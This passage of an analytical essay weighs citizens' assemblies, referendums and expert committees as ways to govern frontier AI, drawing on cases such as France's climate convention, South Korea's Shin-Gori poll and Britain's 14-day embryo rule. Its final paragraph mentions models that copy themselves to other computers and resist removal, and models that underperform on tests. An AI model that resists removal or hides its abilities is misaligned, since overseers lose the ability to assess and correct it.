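People also trusted the British Columbia assembly for different reasons. Himmelroos and colleagues cite a study of the 2005 vote, which found that people with populist attitudes were especially likely to trust the assembly if they thought it included people like them. Those without such attitudes were more likely to follow its advice if they thought its members had become experts. A panel on frontier AI would need to convince both groups, so its organizers would have to publicize both who the members were and how much they had learned.

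### France's 149 proposals

The French climate convention left most decisions to politicians. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 residents looked for fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

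The members made 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three, including a speed limit of 110 kilometers per hour on motorways and a tax on large dividends. The government and parliament weakened or dropped many others. In early 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre counted about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unchanged and about half as rejected. The government, which also counted partial adoption, claimed a much better record. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

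Macron had good democratic grounds for refusing the 150-member assembly's speed limit, since he was elected and polls found that most French people opposed it. His mistake was promising not to refuse the assembly's recommendations, which made an ordinary political decision look like a betrayal. A legislature that sponsors a panel on frontier AI would be safer saying beforehand which recommendations it has the power to carry out, and committing to answer each one in writing by a set date.

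Giving an assembly a narrower task also helps. Finland's government asked a climate jury of 33 people to comment on 14 measures it was already considering. The jury criticized some of them, and several of its arguments appeared in the final plan, according to Himmelroos and colleagues.

### Oregon's one-page statement

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, gives voters its panel's reasons. Organizers bring together about 20 randomly chosen voters for four or five days to study a measure on the state ballot. The panel hears from both campaigns and from independent experts, then writes a single page with the most important facts and the best arguments on each side. The state prints this page in the pamphlet it mails to voters. Nobody has to follow the panel's view, so Lafont can accept this kind of panel.

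Voters don't automatically follow a panel's recommendation. In 2010 the panels opposed longer minimum sentences for some repeat offenders by 21 to 3 and supported medical marijuana dispensaries by 13 to 11. Voters passed the first measure and rejected the second. In 2014 a panel opposed requiring labels on genetically modified food by 11 to 9, and the measure lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. The panel could have changed a result that close, but nobody can tell whether it did.

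Már and Gastil, in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, used survey experiments to study citizen panels in three US states. The panels could change how people intended to vote and teach them more than the ordinary voter pamphlet did. Yet on average, respondents were unsure whether to trust the panels or leaned towards distrust. Trust was higher among people of color, poorer people and younger people. Giving respondents details about how the panels worked did not increase their trust.

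The effects on votes and knowledge hardly depended on trust in the panel. If people had been copying the panel, those who trusted it should have changed their minds much more than those who didn't. They seem instead to have responded to the information and arguments they read. This partly answers Lafont's objection, since she wants panels to provide exactly that.

Oregon's method would suit a ballot measure on AI. If the measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media planned for California had reached the ballot, a panel could have told voters that the merged text no longer let families sue over harm from chatbots. The United States has no national referendums, so the method can't help with a federal law, though a panel could brief Congress in the same one-page form.

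### Do people accept decisions they dislike?

Himmelroos and colleagues told some people that the Finnish jurors had heard from experts. They also varied whether people read that university researchers had organized the jury, that organizers had picked members to reflect the population, or what the members had recommended about food prices. Only the recommendation changed overall trust, which averaged about 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who read it and 5.2 among those who didn't. But learning how organizers had picked the members made people more likely to think that the jury represented diverse views and would influence policy.

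Himmelroos and colleagues describe the effect of the recommendation as very large and write that it explains over half of the variation in trust. Their figures imply that it explains less than 1 percent. All the experimental changes together explain about 1.3 percent of the variation, and "over half" seems to be the recommendation's share of that 1.3 percent.

The recommendation was also easy to like. The jury wanted to make climate-friendly food cheaper without artificially raising the price of anything else. Reading it increased trust even among people who opposed stronger climate policy, but they had little to lose from it. A comparable recommendation on AI might be more public money for safety research. Winning support for delaying the release of a popular new model by three months would be much harder.

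Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 181 online workers and three disputed policies, including a $30 minimum wage. Every participant saw decisions that went against their stated views. Some could first explore a chart of other people's predicted positions and listen to recordings in which those people described their own experiences. Participants who used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

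This is encouraging, but nobody's wages depended on the outcome. People who lose their jobs to AI, or who wait longer for a treatment because of a safety rule, may find a recommendation harder to accept. Lafont discusses a survey in Northern Ireland about a real assembly. Respondents were more willing to accept its conclusions if they thought the members were like them, even after the researchers controlled for whether respondents liked those conclusions. They also wanted the assembly to include people from the opposing camp. An AI panel could use both findings by publishing interviews with its members, including those who voted against the final recommendation.

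### Landemore's three tiers

In 2026 several people proposed taking public deliberation on AI worldwide. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore would ideally spend a few years holding assemblies in as many countries as possible. She doubts there is enough time, so she proposes three tiers that run at different speeds.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft "global constitution" within months. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online, and AI systems would facilitate. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts.

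Companies have already shown that they can collect opinions from all over the world quickly. In 2022, almost 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in online discussions for Meta about harassment in virtual reality. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In 2025, an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 of Anthropic's users in 159 countries within a week. None of these projects had to produce a text that governments would accept.

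### A witness to a slowdown

About a month later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, made a more specific proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). The heads of several AI companies had agreed in September that the industry should slow down. Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among company heads isn't enough, because both companies and governments fear that a rival will race ahead.

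They compare this to the stag hunt, a game that goes back to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Everyone would prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only from fear that someone else will. In the AI version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

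Some invented numbers show how this works. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

Slowing down is better for the country if it expects its rival to slow down (4 against 3), and racing is better if it expects the rival to race (2 against 0). If the rival slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is therefore the better choice when p is above two-thirds.

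Landemore and Tang conclude that rival AI companies and governments need assurance more than force, and that assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. AI companies have promised to give independent evaluators access, but evaluators hired by a company to judge it by its own risk limits can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

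Players in the stag hunt would also need a lot of assurance about each other. If five rivals all have to hold back, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. That is below the two-thirds needed in the example, so a country or company that was 90 percent sure of each rival would still race.

A bigger difficulty is that the race may not be a stag hunt. Suppose a lead is worth 5 to a country that keeps control of its AI and nothing to one that loses control. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 40 percent values the lead at 3, as in the table. One that puts it at 10 percent values the lead at 4.5, which is more than the 4 it gets from a shared slowdown, so it will race whatever its rival does. If this is true of both sides, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a witness can't solve it, because each side would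 race even if it were certain that the other would slow down.

So Landemore and Tang's plan doesn't avoid the disagreement among experts. Governments that believe the worried experts may need only assurance, but those that believe the sceptics would need penalties or some other reason to slow down.

It is also unclear how much a citizens' assembly would add to the work of the evaluators. Its members couldn't inspect a data center or tell whether a company was hiding a training run. They could help choose the evaluators, question them in public and announce whether companies had kept their promises. That might make it harder for a government to suppress a bad report, but a rival government would probably still want its own inspectors.

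### The Citizens' Track at the UN

Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition of mainly nonprofits and universities, is campaigning for the least ambitious proposal. It wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the center of international AI governance. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which also ran the People's Panel on AI. The coalition published a white paper in July 2026 and then sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments discuss AI but don't make binding rules.

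The campaign grew out of earlier work on how a worldwide process could work. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several designs. In one, partners would hold local dialogues within a common framework and combine the results in a global report. In another, an expert group would pay existing assemblies to consider AI, for example by asking a permanent climate assembly about AI's environmental effects. These designs are cheaper than flying people to a single meeting, and local partners could use the results even if the UN ignored them.

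### Speed

Landemore's first tier is by far the fastest, because the companies already have the users and the software. But collecting answers is easier than getting a text agreed. Ireland took about a year and a half to get from its assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum, even though the government had authority over everyone who voted. Negotiations over a global text could easily take longer than Landemore's "months". She answers that the quick draft would at least exist if time ran out.

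A global assembly acting as a witness to a slowdown would have to be in place before the slowdown began, because Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would barely be enough time to send out invitations. A permanent assembly could respond faster and agree in advance on what would count as breaking a promise.

It is not yet clear whether the slower plans can keep up with AI. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) expected a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which had begun with climate change, to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

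### Company control

The fastest plan also gives companies the most control. OpenAI would in effect ask its customers whether it should slow down, and its own model would summarize what they said. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that when companies run public consultations, they decide which questions are open and whether to act on the answers. Companies may leave out whatever threatens their business. Cohen and Suzor want outside groups to be able to organize, obtain independent information and challenge a company's decisions through bodies the company doesn't control.

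Landemore admits the problem and suggests using models from several companies, so that their disagreements are recorded, and having the UN convene the final assembly, so that companies don't own the result. The models might still agree on points that favor the whole industry. Her examples also support Cohen and Suzor. Despite the 2023 experiment, Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution for Claude with a small internal team and some outside experts. OpenAI paid for ten trial projects on public input in 2023, and Landemore, who advised that program, says it led to nothing on the scale OpenAI's reach would have allowed.

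An independent body could reduce the risk by writing the questions and giving outside researchers the anonymized answers so they could check the summary. Landemore and Tang's assembly would be independent of companies from the start, but it would need funders, who would have to be kept from choosing the evaluators or the agenda.

### Who would be represented?

A billion users aren't a random sample of humanity. Annenberg's summer survey found that heavy AI users were much less pessimistic about the technology than Americans who had not used it recently. A consultation inside a chatbot would collect views mostly from users, and adding another hundred million of them wouldn't correct this bias.

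The models could add their own bias. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with people surveyed in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and some models were more secular or individualistic than any society. Landemore would publish results by region to keep real differences visible. She also notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. But the correction often took more than a century. This history is a reason to make the first draft easy to change, but it doesn't justify treating that draft as legitimate.

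Choosing a global assembly by lot would solve much of this but create another problem. If 100 members reflected the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. This would be fair to individuals, but the US government might not consider a body with four times as many Chinese members as American ones credible. Giving the two countries equal numbers of seats would reassure their governments but be unfair to everyone else.

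### Can any of this bind a state?

None of the three proposals could force a government to do anything. Landemore compares her global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke against violators. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and favorable arrangements for chips.

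The comparison supports her argument less than it seems to. Governments adopted the Declaration themselves, in a UN vote in 1948, and the binding treaties they based on it took effect only in 1976. A text written by AI companies' users would lack governments' consent at first and would have to influence governments within a few years. The penalties would also depend on the states that make the chips and host the leading laboratories. If the United States refused to take part, hardly anyone could cut off its supply of chips.

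The Global Citizens' Assembly has the same weakness. Patel and Wilson name Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu among its backers, none of which is a leading AI power. Climate assemblies have had influence where a government with the power to act had asked for advice, as in Finland. For an assembly to have similar influence over frontier AI, the United States and China would have to agree to more than a seat for citizens at the UN. They could promise to respond publicly to an assembly's recommendations, or to admit evaluators approved by the assembly to their laboratories. Either promise would be easier to get than a binding vote, and outsiders could see whether the governments had kept it.

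## What nuclear power, genetically modified crops and embryo research show

It will take years to find out which rules on frontier AI last, but the rules on nuclear power, genetically modified crops and embryo research have a longer record. Governments had to regulate all three while specialists or the public were divided, and they tried most of the methods that people now propose for AI.

### Austria votes on a finished reactor

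Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and never switched it on. In the early 1970s more than half of the people in the region favored the plant and over 30 percent were indifferent, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*. Protests spread later in the decade. The government assumed that its critics lacked information, so from autumn 1976 it held public debates in which specialists discussed the arguments for and against. Opponents filled the halls, denounced the specialists as the nuclear lobby and got national news coverage. They also had scientists on their side, including the geologist Alexander Tollmann, who led one of the main campaigns against the plant.

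Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats wanted to open the plant but not to take sole responsibility for it. The conservative People's Party, which had long supported nuclear power, now said that the safety questions were unresolved. Kreisky therefore agreed to a referendum, held on November 5, 1978. Polls had predicted a clear yes, but 1,606,308 people (50.47 percent) voted against opening the plant and 1,576,839 voted in favor, according to Zwentendorf's *The year 1978*. Turnout was 64.1 percent, so just under a third of registered voters voted against it.

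The result is hard to read as a verdict on reactor safety. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. Bayer thinks the People's Party mattered most. It did not ask its supporters to vote yes, and many people in its strongholds stayed home. The margin was only 29,469 votes, so either factor could have decided the outcome.

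Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December. Public opinion then moved towards opening the plant, but both large parties had said that reversing the ban would take another referendum, and the Social Democrats failed to secure one in March 1985. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 ended the debate. Austria's constitution now forbids putting a nuclear plant into operation, as Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* notes. The unused plant cost 14 billion schillings, about 1 billion euros, according to Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*. For its first seven years, the ban survived more because politicians accepted that only voters could reverse it than because Austrians agreed with it.

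### South Korea asks 471 people

In 2017 Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea after promising to scrap two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, that were 28.8 percent complete. Most nuclear specialists opposed this. Their professional association, the Korean Nuclear Society, said in *대안 없는 탈핵 주장에 대한 한국원자력학회의 입장* (2017) that calls to abandon nuclear power exaggerated the danger. Critics replied that almost 4 million people lived within 30 kilometers of the site and that active faults lay nearby. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) adds that many Koreans had stopped trusting the specialists after the industry covered up a blackout at one plant and falsified safety documents for reactor parts. Lim's *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors* (2017) reported that the wider public was divided over the two reactors.

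Moon suspended construction and promised to follow the result of a deliberative poll. *Why deliberative polling?*, an opinion piece in the Korea JoongAng Daily, defended the idea by asking whose values technocrats would use if they decided alone.

Participedia describes how a nine-member committee ran the process. The committee surveyed 20,000 people, drew 500 by lot from the 5,981 who were willing to take part, and balanced the group by age, sex and opinion on the reactors. Participants received a 70-page book with one chapter by each camp, and half the copies had the chapters in reverse order. They also watched online lectures and then spent three days together questioning both sides. Of the 500, 471 completed the process.

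Specialists checked the numbers in the book but not the other claims. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that it had objected to 19 statements in the opponents' chapter, and that the final text corrected two, added notes to five and left 12 unchanged. The dispute closely resembles the one over fact-checking at the Dutch climate assembly, except that in Korea the majority of specialists felt cheated.

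*신고리 원전 공론조사 데이터 분석을 통한 기술 시민권 탐색* (김, 김 and colleagues, 2018) traced how each participant's opinion changed. Its table combines undecided participants with those who said they didn't know.

| Opinion in the first survey | Ended for finishing the reactors | Ended for stopping | Still undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 161 | 10 | 2 | 173 |
| Stop | 23 | 108 | 6 | 137 |
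| Undecided | 81 | 73 | 7 | 161 |
| Total | 265 | 191 | 15 | 471 |

The committee also made everyone choose one side, and 59.5 percent chose to finish the reactors.

김 and colleagues report that 41.8 percent of participants gave a different answer at the end than at the start. About four-fifths of those people had started without an opinion, and only 33 people switched sides. Among people who had an opinion, support for finishing the reactors rose only from 56 to 58 percent. The process mainly helped undecided people make up their minds, and they split almost evenly.

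Environmental campaigners called the process unfair because the other side was ahead from the start. This is a weak objection to the sampling, since a group that mirrors the public should begin with the public's views. Some commentators complained instead that halting construction first had pressured participants to vote against the reactors. A better criticism is that people near the site had little influence, since only six of the 471 participants lived in Ulsan, the city where the reactors stand.

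The participants also answered a broader question about the future of nuclear power, and 53.2 percent wanted to reduce it, 35.5 percent to maintain it and 9.7 percent to expand it. *韓国におけるエネルギー政策転換と「民意」* (Isozaki, 2018) suggests that people wanted less nuclear power eventually but thought the country could not replace it immediately. This position is consistent, and a referendum on the two reactors alone would not have revealed it.

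Moon accepted the result two days after the committee announced it. He resumed construction and said there would be no further reactors. Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* that the pause had cost about 100 billion won, compared with the 1.6 trillion already spent on the project. Many environmental groups said they respected the outcome although they had lost. This is better evidence of losers' consent than the online experiments offer, because these groups cared a great deal about the decision.

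The decision on the two reactors lasted, and the first, now called Saeul 3, achieved a sustained chain reaction on April 12, 2026 (World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Korea's Saeul plant starts up*). But Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned the advice to reduce nuclear power when he scrapped the phase-out in 2022 (World Nuclear News' *Operating permit issued for South Korea's Saeul 3*). In June 2026 the state-run nuclear company chose sites for two more large reactors and a small one (World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026)).

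The wider public may never have shared the participants' wish for less nuclear power. In an August 2018 poll, 69.3 percent of respondents wanted the government to maintain or expand it (Nam's *7 in 10 Koreans approve of nuclear power* (2018)), whereas 45.2 percent of the participants had wanted this. The Korean Nuclear Society released the 2018 poll and had an interest in the result, but in two polls for a government ministry in January 2026, more than 60 percent also favored new reactors (Financial News' *Over 60% of the public supports nuclear power plants* (2026)). An elected president had the right to reverse the policy of reducing nuclear power, which 53 percent of the 471 participants had supported.

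Deliberative polls don't always favor the industry. Japan held one on nuclear power in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, and Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The government then set a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost an election that December and its successor dropped the goal.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for example so that they survive a weedkiller. In the 1980s nobody had much experience of growing them outdoors, and specialists disagreed about how they might affect other plants and wildlife.

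As early as 1987, the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, consulted lay people on gene technology in industry and farming at its first consensus conference. At these conferences, about 15 residents prepare over two weekends and choose what to ask. They then question specialists in public for several days and write a report they all agree on. After the 1987 conference, parliament excluded genetic work on animals from the country's first biotechnology research program, which ran until 1990. Later panels also influenced debate, but they only advised parliament, and the board depended on politicians' goodwill. Denmark abolished it as a public body in 2012, and it continues as a foundation.

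Swiss voters have twice decided on proposals to restrict genetic modification. In 1998 they rejected, by 67 to 33 percent, a ban on genetically modified animals, the release of any modified organism into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. In November 2005, 55.7 percent approved a much narrower rule, a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops commercially. Every canton voted in favor, although the government and parliament had recommended rejecting it. The moratorium still allowed research field trials and the sale of imported GM food. The two votes suggest that people who won't accept a sweeping ban may accept a temporary limit on one activity. However, parliament kept extending the moratorium, and it was still in force 20 years after the vote.

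In June and July 2003, the British government funded "GM Nation?", a public debate about genetically modified (GM) crops that involved hundreds of local meetings. Anyone could attend or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned one. Of these, 86 percent disagreed with the statement that they would be happy to eat GM food.

The main weakness was that participants selected themselves and campaign groups encouraged their supporters to take part. The psychologist Nick Pidgeon and colleagues surveyed a representative sample soon afterwards and found 36 percent opposed to GM food, 13 percent in favor and many people in between. The questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the debate clearly made opposition look far more widespread than it was, even though opponents did outnumber supporters. The organizers had also run discussion groups with 77 people who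 were not activists, who became more worried as they learned more.

The timing was just as bad, because the debate ended days before the government's scientific review appeared and about three months before the results of large field trials. Participants therefore judged GM crops without the best evidence. The trials found that growing GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for farmland wildlife than growing ordinary varieties, while growing GM maize was better.

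In March 2004 the government decided to judge each crop separately. It opposed the beet and rape and approved one kind of maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop unprofitable. British farmers have not grown GM crops commercially since, although no law banned them outright.

### Did the public ignore the evidence?

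Supporters of GM crops say these cases show what happens when governments base policy on public fear. Specialists now largely agree that GM food on the market is as safe to eat as other food. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined about 900 studies and found no good evidence that it harms health. In a 2014 Pew survey, 88 percent of scientists in a large American association called GM food safe, compared with 37 percent of the public. A research program that Switzerland funded during its moratorium reported in 2012 that the GM crops it had studied did not harm health or the environment, but parliament still extended the moratorium.

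This is a serious objection, because a precautionary rule is supposed to end when the evidence improves. Caution also had drawbacks. Golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, was meant to prevent blindness and death in poor children, but it spent about 20 years in development and regulatory disputes.

The usual reply is that the dispute was about more than food safety. In "GM Nation?", 93 percent of people who filled in the questionnaire agreed that profit, not the public interest, drove the technology. Many opponents disliked a few companies owning patented seeds, and organic farmers feared that pollen from GM fields would contaminate their crops. Swiss farmers thought their food would sell more easily if they could call the country's agriculture GM-free. The National Academies' report supports some of the concern about farming, since it found that weeds resistant to the main weedkiller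 had become a major problem in some places.

The reply explains why better safety evidence didn't change policy, but it doesn't show that a moratorium was the right policy. Worries about patents are a reason to change patent rules, whereas a ban on planting also blocks crops that a public university might give away. If people object to AI because a few companies control it, proof that a model is safe won't satisfy them. Lawmakers would do better to consider ownership separately than to try to address it through a safety rule.

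### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain had a harder moral disagreement over research on human embryos. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF) was born in 1978, and researchers wanted to study embryos in the laboratory. Some people thought this was no different from experimenting on a child, while others saw an early embryo as a tiny cluster of cells, and more biological research couldn't settle which view was right.

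In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 people under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and the embryologist Anne McLaren. They asked how the law should treat an embryo rather than trying to agree on when life begins. Their 1984 report recommended requiring researchers to have a license and making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization.

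The 14-day limit had a biological basis. At about day 15, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. Until about then, an embryo has no nervous system and can still split into twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual. But there were biological grounds for other limits too. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, for example, had suggested 17 days because the nervous system begins to develop at about that point. Warnock wanted a limit set in days because laboratories could check it easily, without having to decide what an embryo is.

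The members still disagreed. Three opposed all research that would harm an embryo, and another four opposed creating embryos for research. The report included both groups' reasons, so people outside the committee could see that it had heard opposing views. Most AI standards committees can't show that they have done the same.

The 14-day limit nearly failed in parliament. In 1985 members of the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists spent the next few years explaining their work and set up a voluntary licensing body to show that they could follow rules. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days, with parties letting their members vote as they chose. The resulting law also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to license and inspect laboratories.

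The 14-day limit lasted for decades, and many other countries copied it. Parliament's vote gave it authority, and the regulator enforced it. Opponents could see that research was not moving to later stages, and scientists knew what they were allowed to do. The limit was also easy to obey, because until 2016 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for anything like 14 days. That year, two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Once the rule began to restrict research, pressure to change it grew. In 2024 the regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days.

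### Asilomar, where scientists made the rules

American biologists took a different approach to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments because they feared these could create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the work.

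They disagreed about how large the danger was, and nobody had data, so they matched the safeguards to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory precautions, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside. Scientists were to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experiments continued without harm. The rules therefore followed the evidence much more closely than the Swiss moratorium did.

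The whole process took only about two years, and it dealt well with the risk of laboratory accidents. But the organizers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and the rules were written mostly by scientists who wanted to do the experiments. The NIH guidelines also bound only researchers who received federal money.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were not satisfied. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments, and its scientists argued in public about whether this was safe. The city council halted the work and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After more than 100 hours of hearings and meetings, the board recommended allowing the research under rules close to the scientists' own, with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. The board showed that lay people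 could handle a technical dispute if they had enough time, though it spent more hours on one laboratory than the Swiss AI assembly spent on AI as a whole.

### The routes compared

The table applies the four tests to these cases.

| Route and case | Authority | Judgement | Endorsement | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-led: Asilomar | Weak until a federal agency adopted the rules | Good on accidents, but left out ethics and weapons | Untested nationally; Cambridge held its own review | Good: each type of experiment had set safeguards |
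| Mixed committee, then parliament: Warnock | Strong after the 1990 vote | Strong: published dissents and six years of debate | Probable, but no public vote | Very good: inspectors can count days |
| Deliberative: Danish conferences | Advisory | Good: members questioned rival specialists | Untested | Mixed: parliament had to turn advice into rules |
| Deliberative: Shin-Gori | Depended on the president's promise | Good, though discussion time was short | Many losers accepted the decision on the reactors; doubtful for the phase-out | Good for two reactors, poor for "less nuclear power" |
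| Open consultation: "GM Nation?" | Advisory | Weak: the main evidence came too late | Not measurable from volunteers | Produced no rule |
| Direct vote: Zwentendorf | Very strong | Mixed up with party politics | Bare majority of those who voted | Very good: one plant stays closed |
| Direct vote: Swiss moratorium | Very strong | Uneven, and later evidence changed little | Clear majority of those who voted | Very good: inspectors can check fields |

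These cases are famous, so they are not a fair sample of rules about new technologies. Among them, the rules that lasted longest had been approved by a popular or parliamentary vote and restricted something easy to observe. Neither feature makes a rule wise. After voting down the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, Austria built a coal-fired power station a few kilometers away, and coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

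### Why AI is harder

The first difference is that AI changes faster. Britain took six years, from 1984 to 1990, to turn Warnock's report into law, and human embryos developed the same way throughout. An AI panel that took six years would be reporting on models that nobody used anymore. South Korea's deliberative poll took about three months, close to Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. A national government could therefore fit a panel into such a wait, but only if it had already written the materials and recruited the members.

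Private control makes even a short pause harder to arrange. Moon could halt Shin-Gori because a state-run company was building it, and anyone could see whether construction had stopped. Private companies own the leading AI models, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a training run has stopped. GM crops are the closest comparison, since Bayer's withdrawal shows that a company can decide the outcome even after a government has made its choice. With AI, though, the greater worry is that a company would keep training its models after a government had called for a pause.

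Competition between countries also matters more for AI. Austria's ban worked for Austria even though its neighbors ran reactors, and Swiss farmers could avoid GM crops whatever farmers in Iowa planted. If one country stopped developing frontier AI, its people would still face most of the danger from models built elsewhere. A national vote could legitimately impose the burdens of a ban on the nation's own people, but it couldn't secure the safety they had voted for. The older cases offer little help here because none of their rules needed a rival power's cooperation to work.

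Finally, there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI system is. AI's closest equivalent to the 14-day limit on embryo research is a computing threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 calculations used in training. Both limits are easy-to-count proxies for something people care about more. But better training methods can make a computing threshold outdated, whereas the stage an embryo reaches by day 14 stays the same from year to year.

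A legislature could instead limit what a model can do, for example by forbidding the release of any model that can copy itself to other computers and resist removal. Such a limit would be easiest to agree on before any company's product had crossed it, just as Britain set its 14-day limit on embryo research when no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for nearly that long. But compliance would be harder to check than it is with embryos, because specialists would have to keep updating the tests and a model might perform below its actual ability on them.
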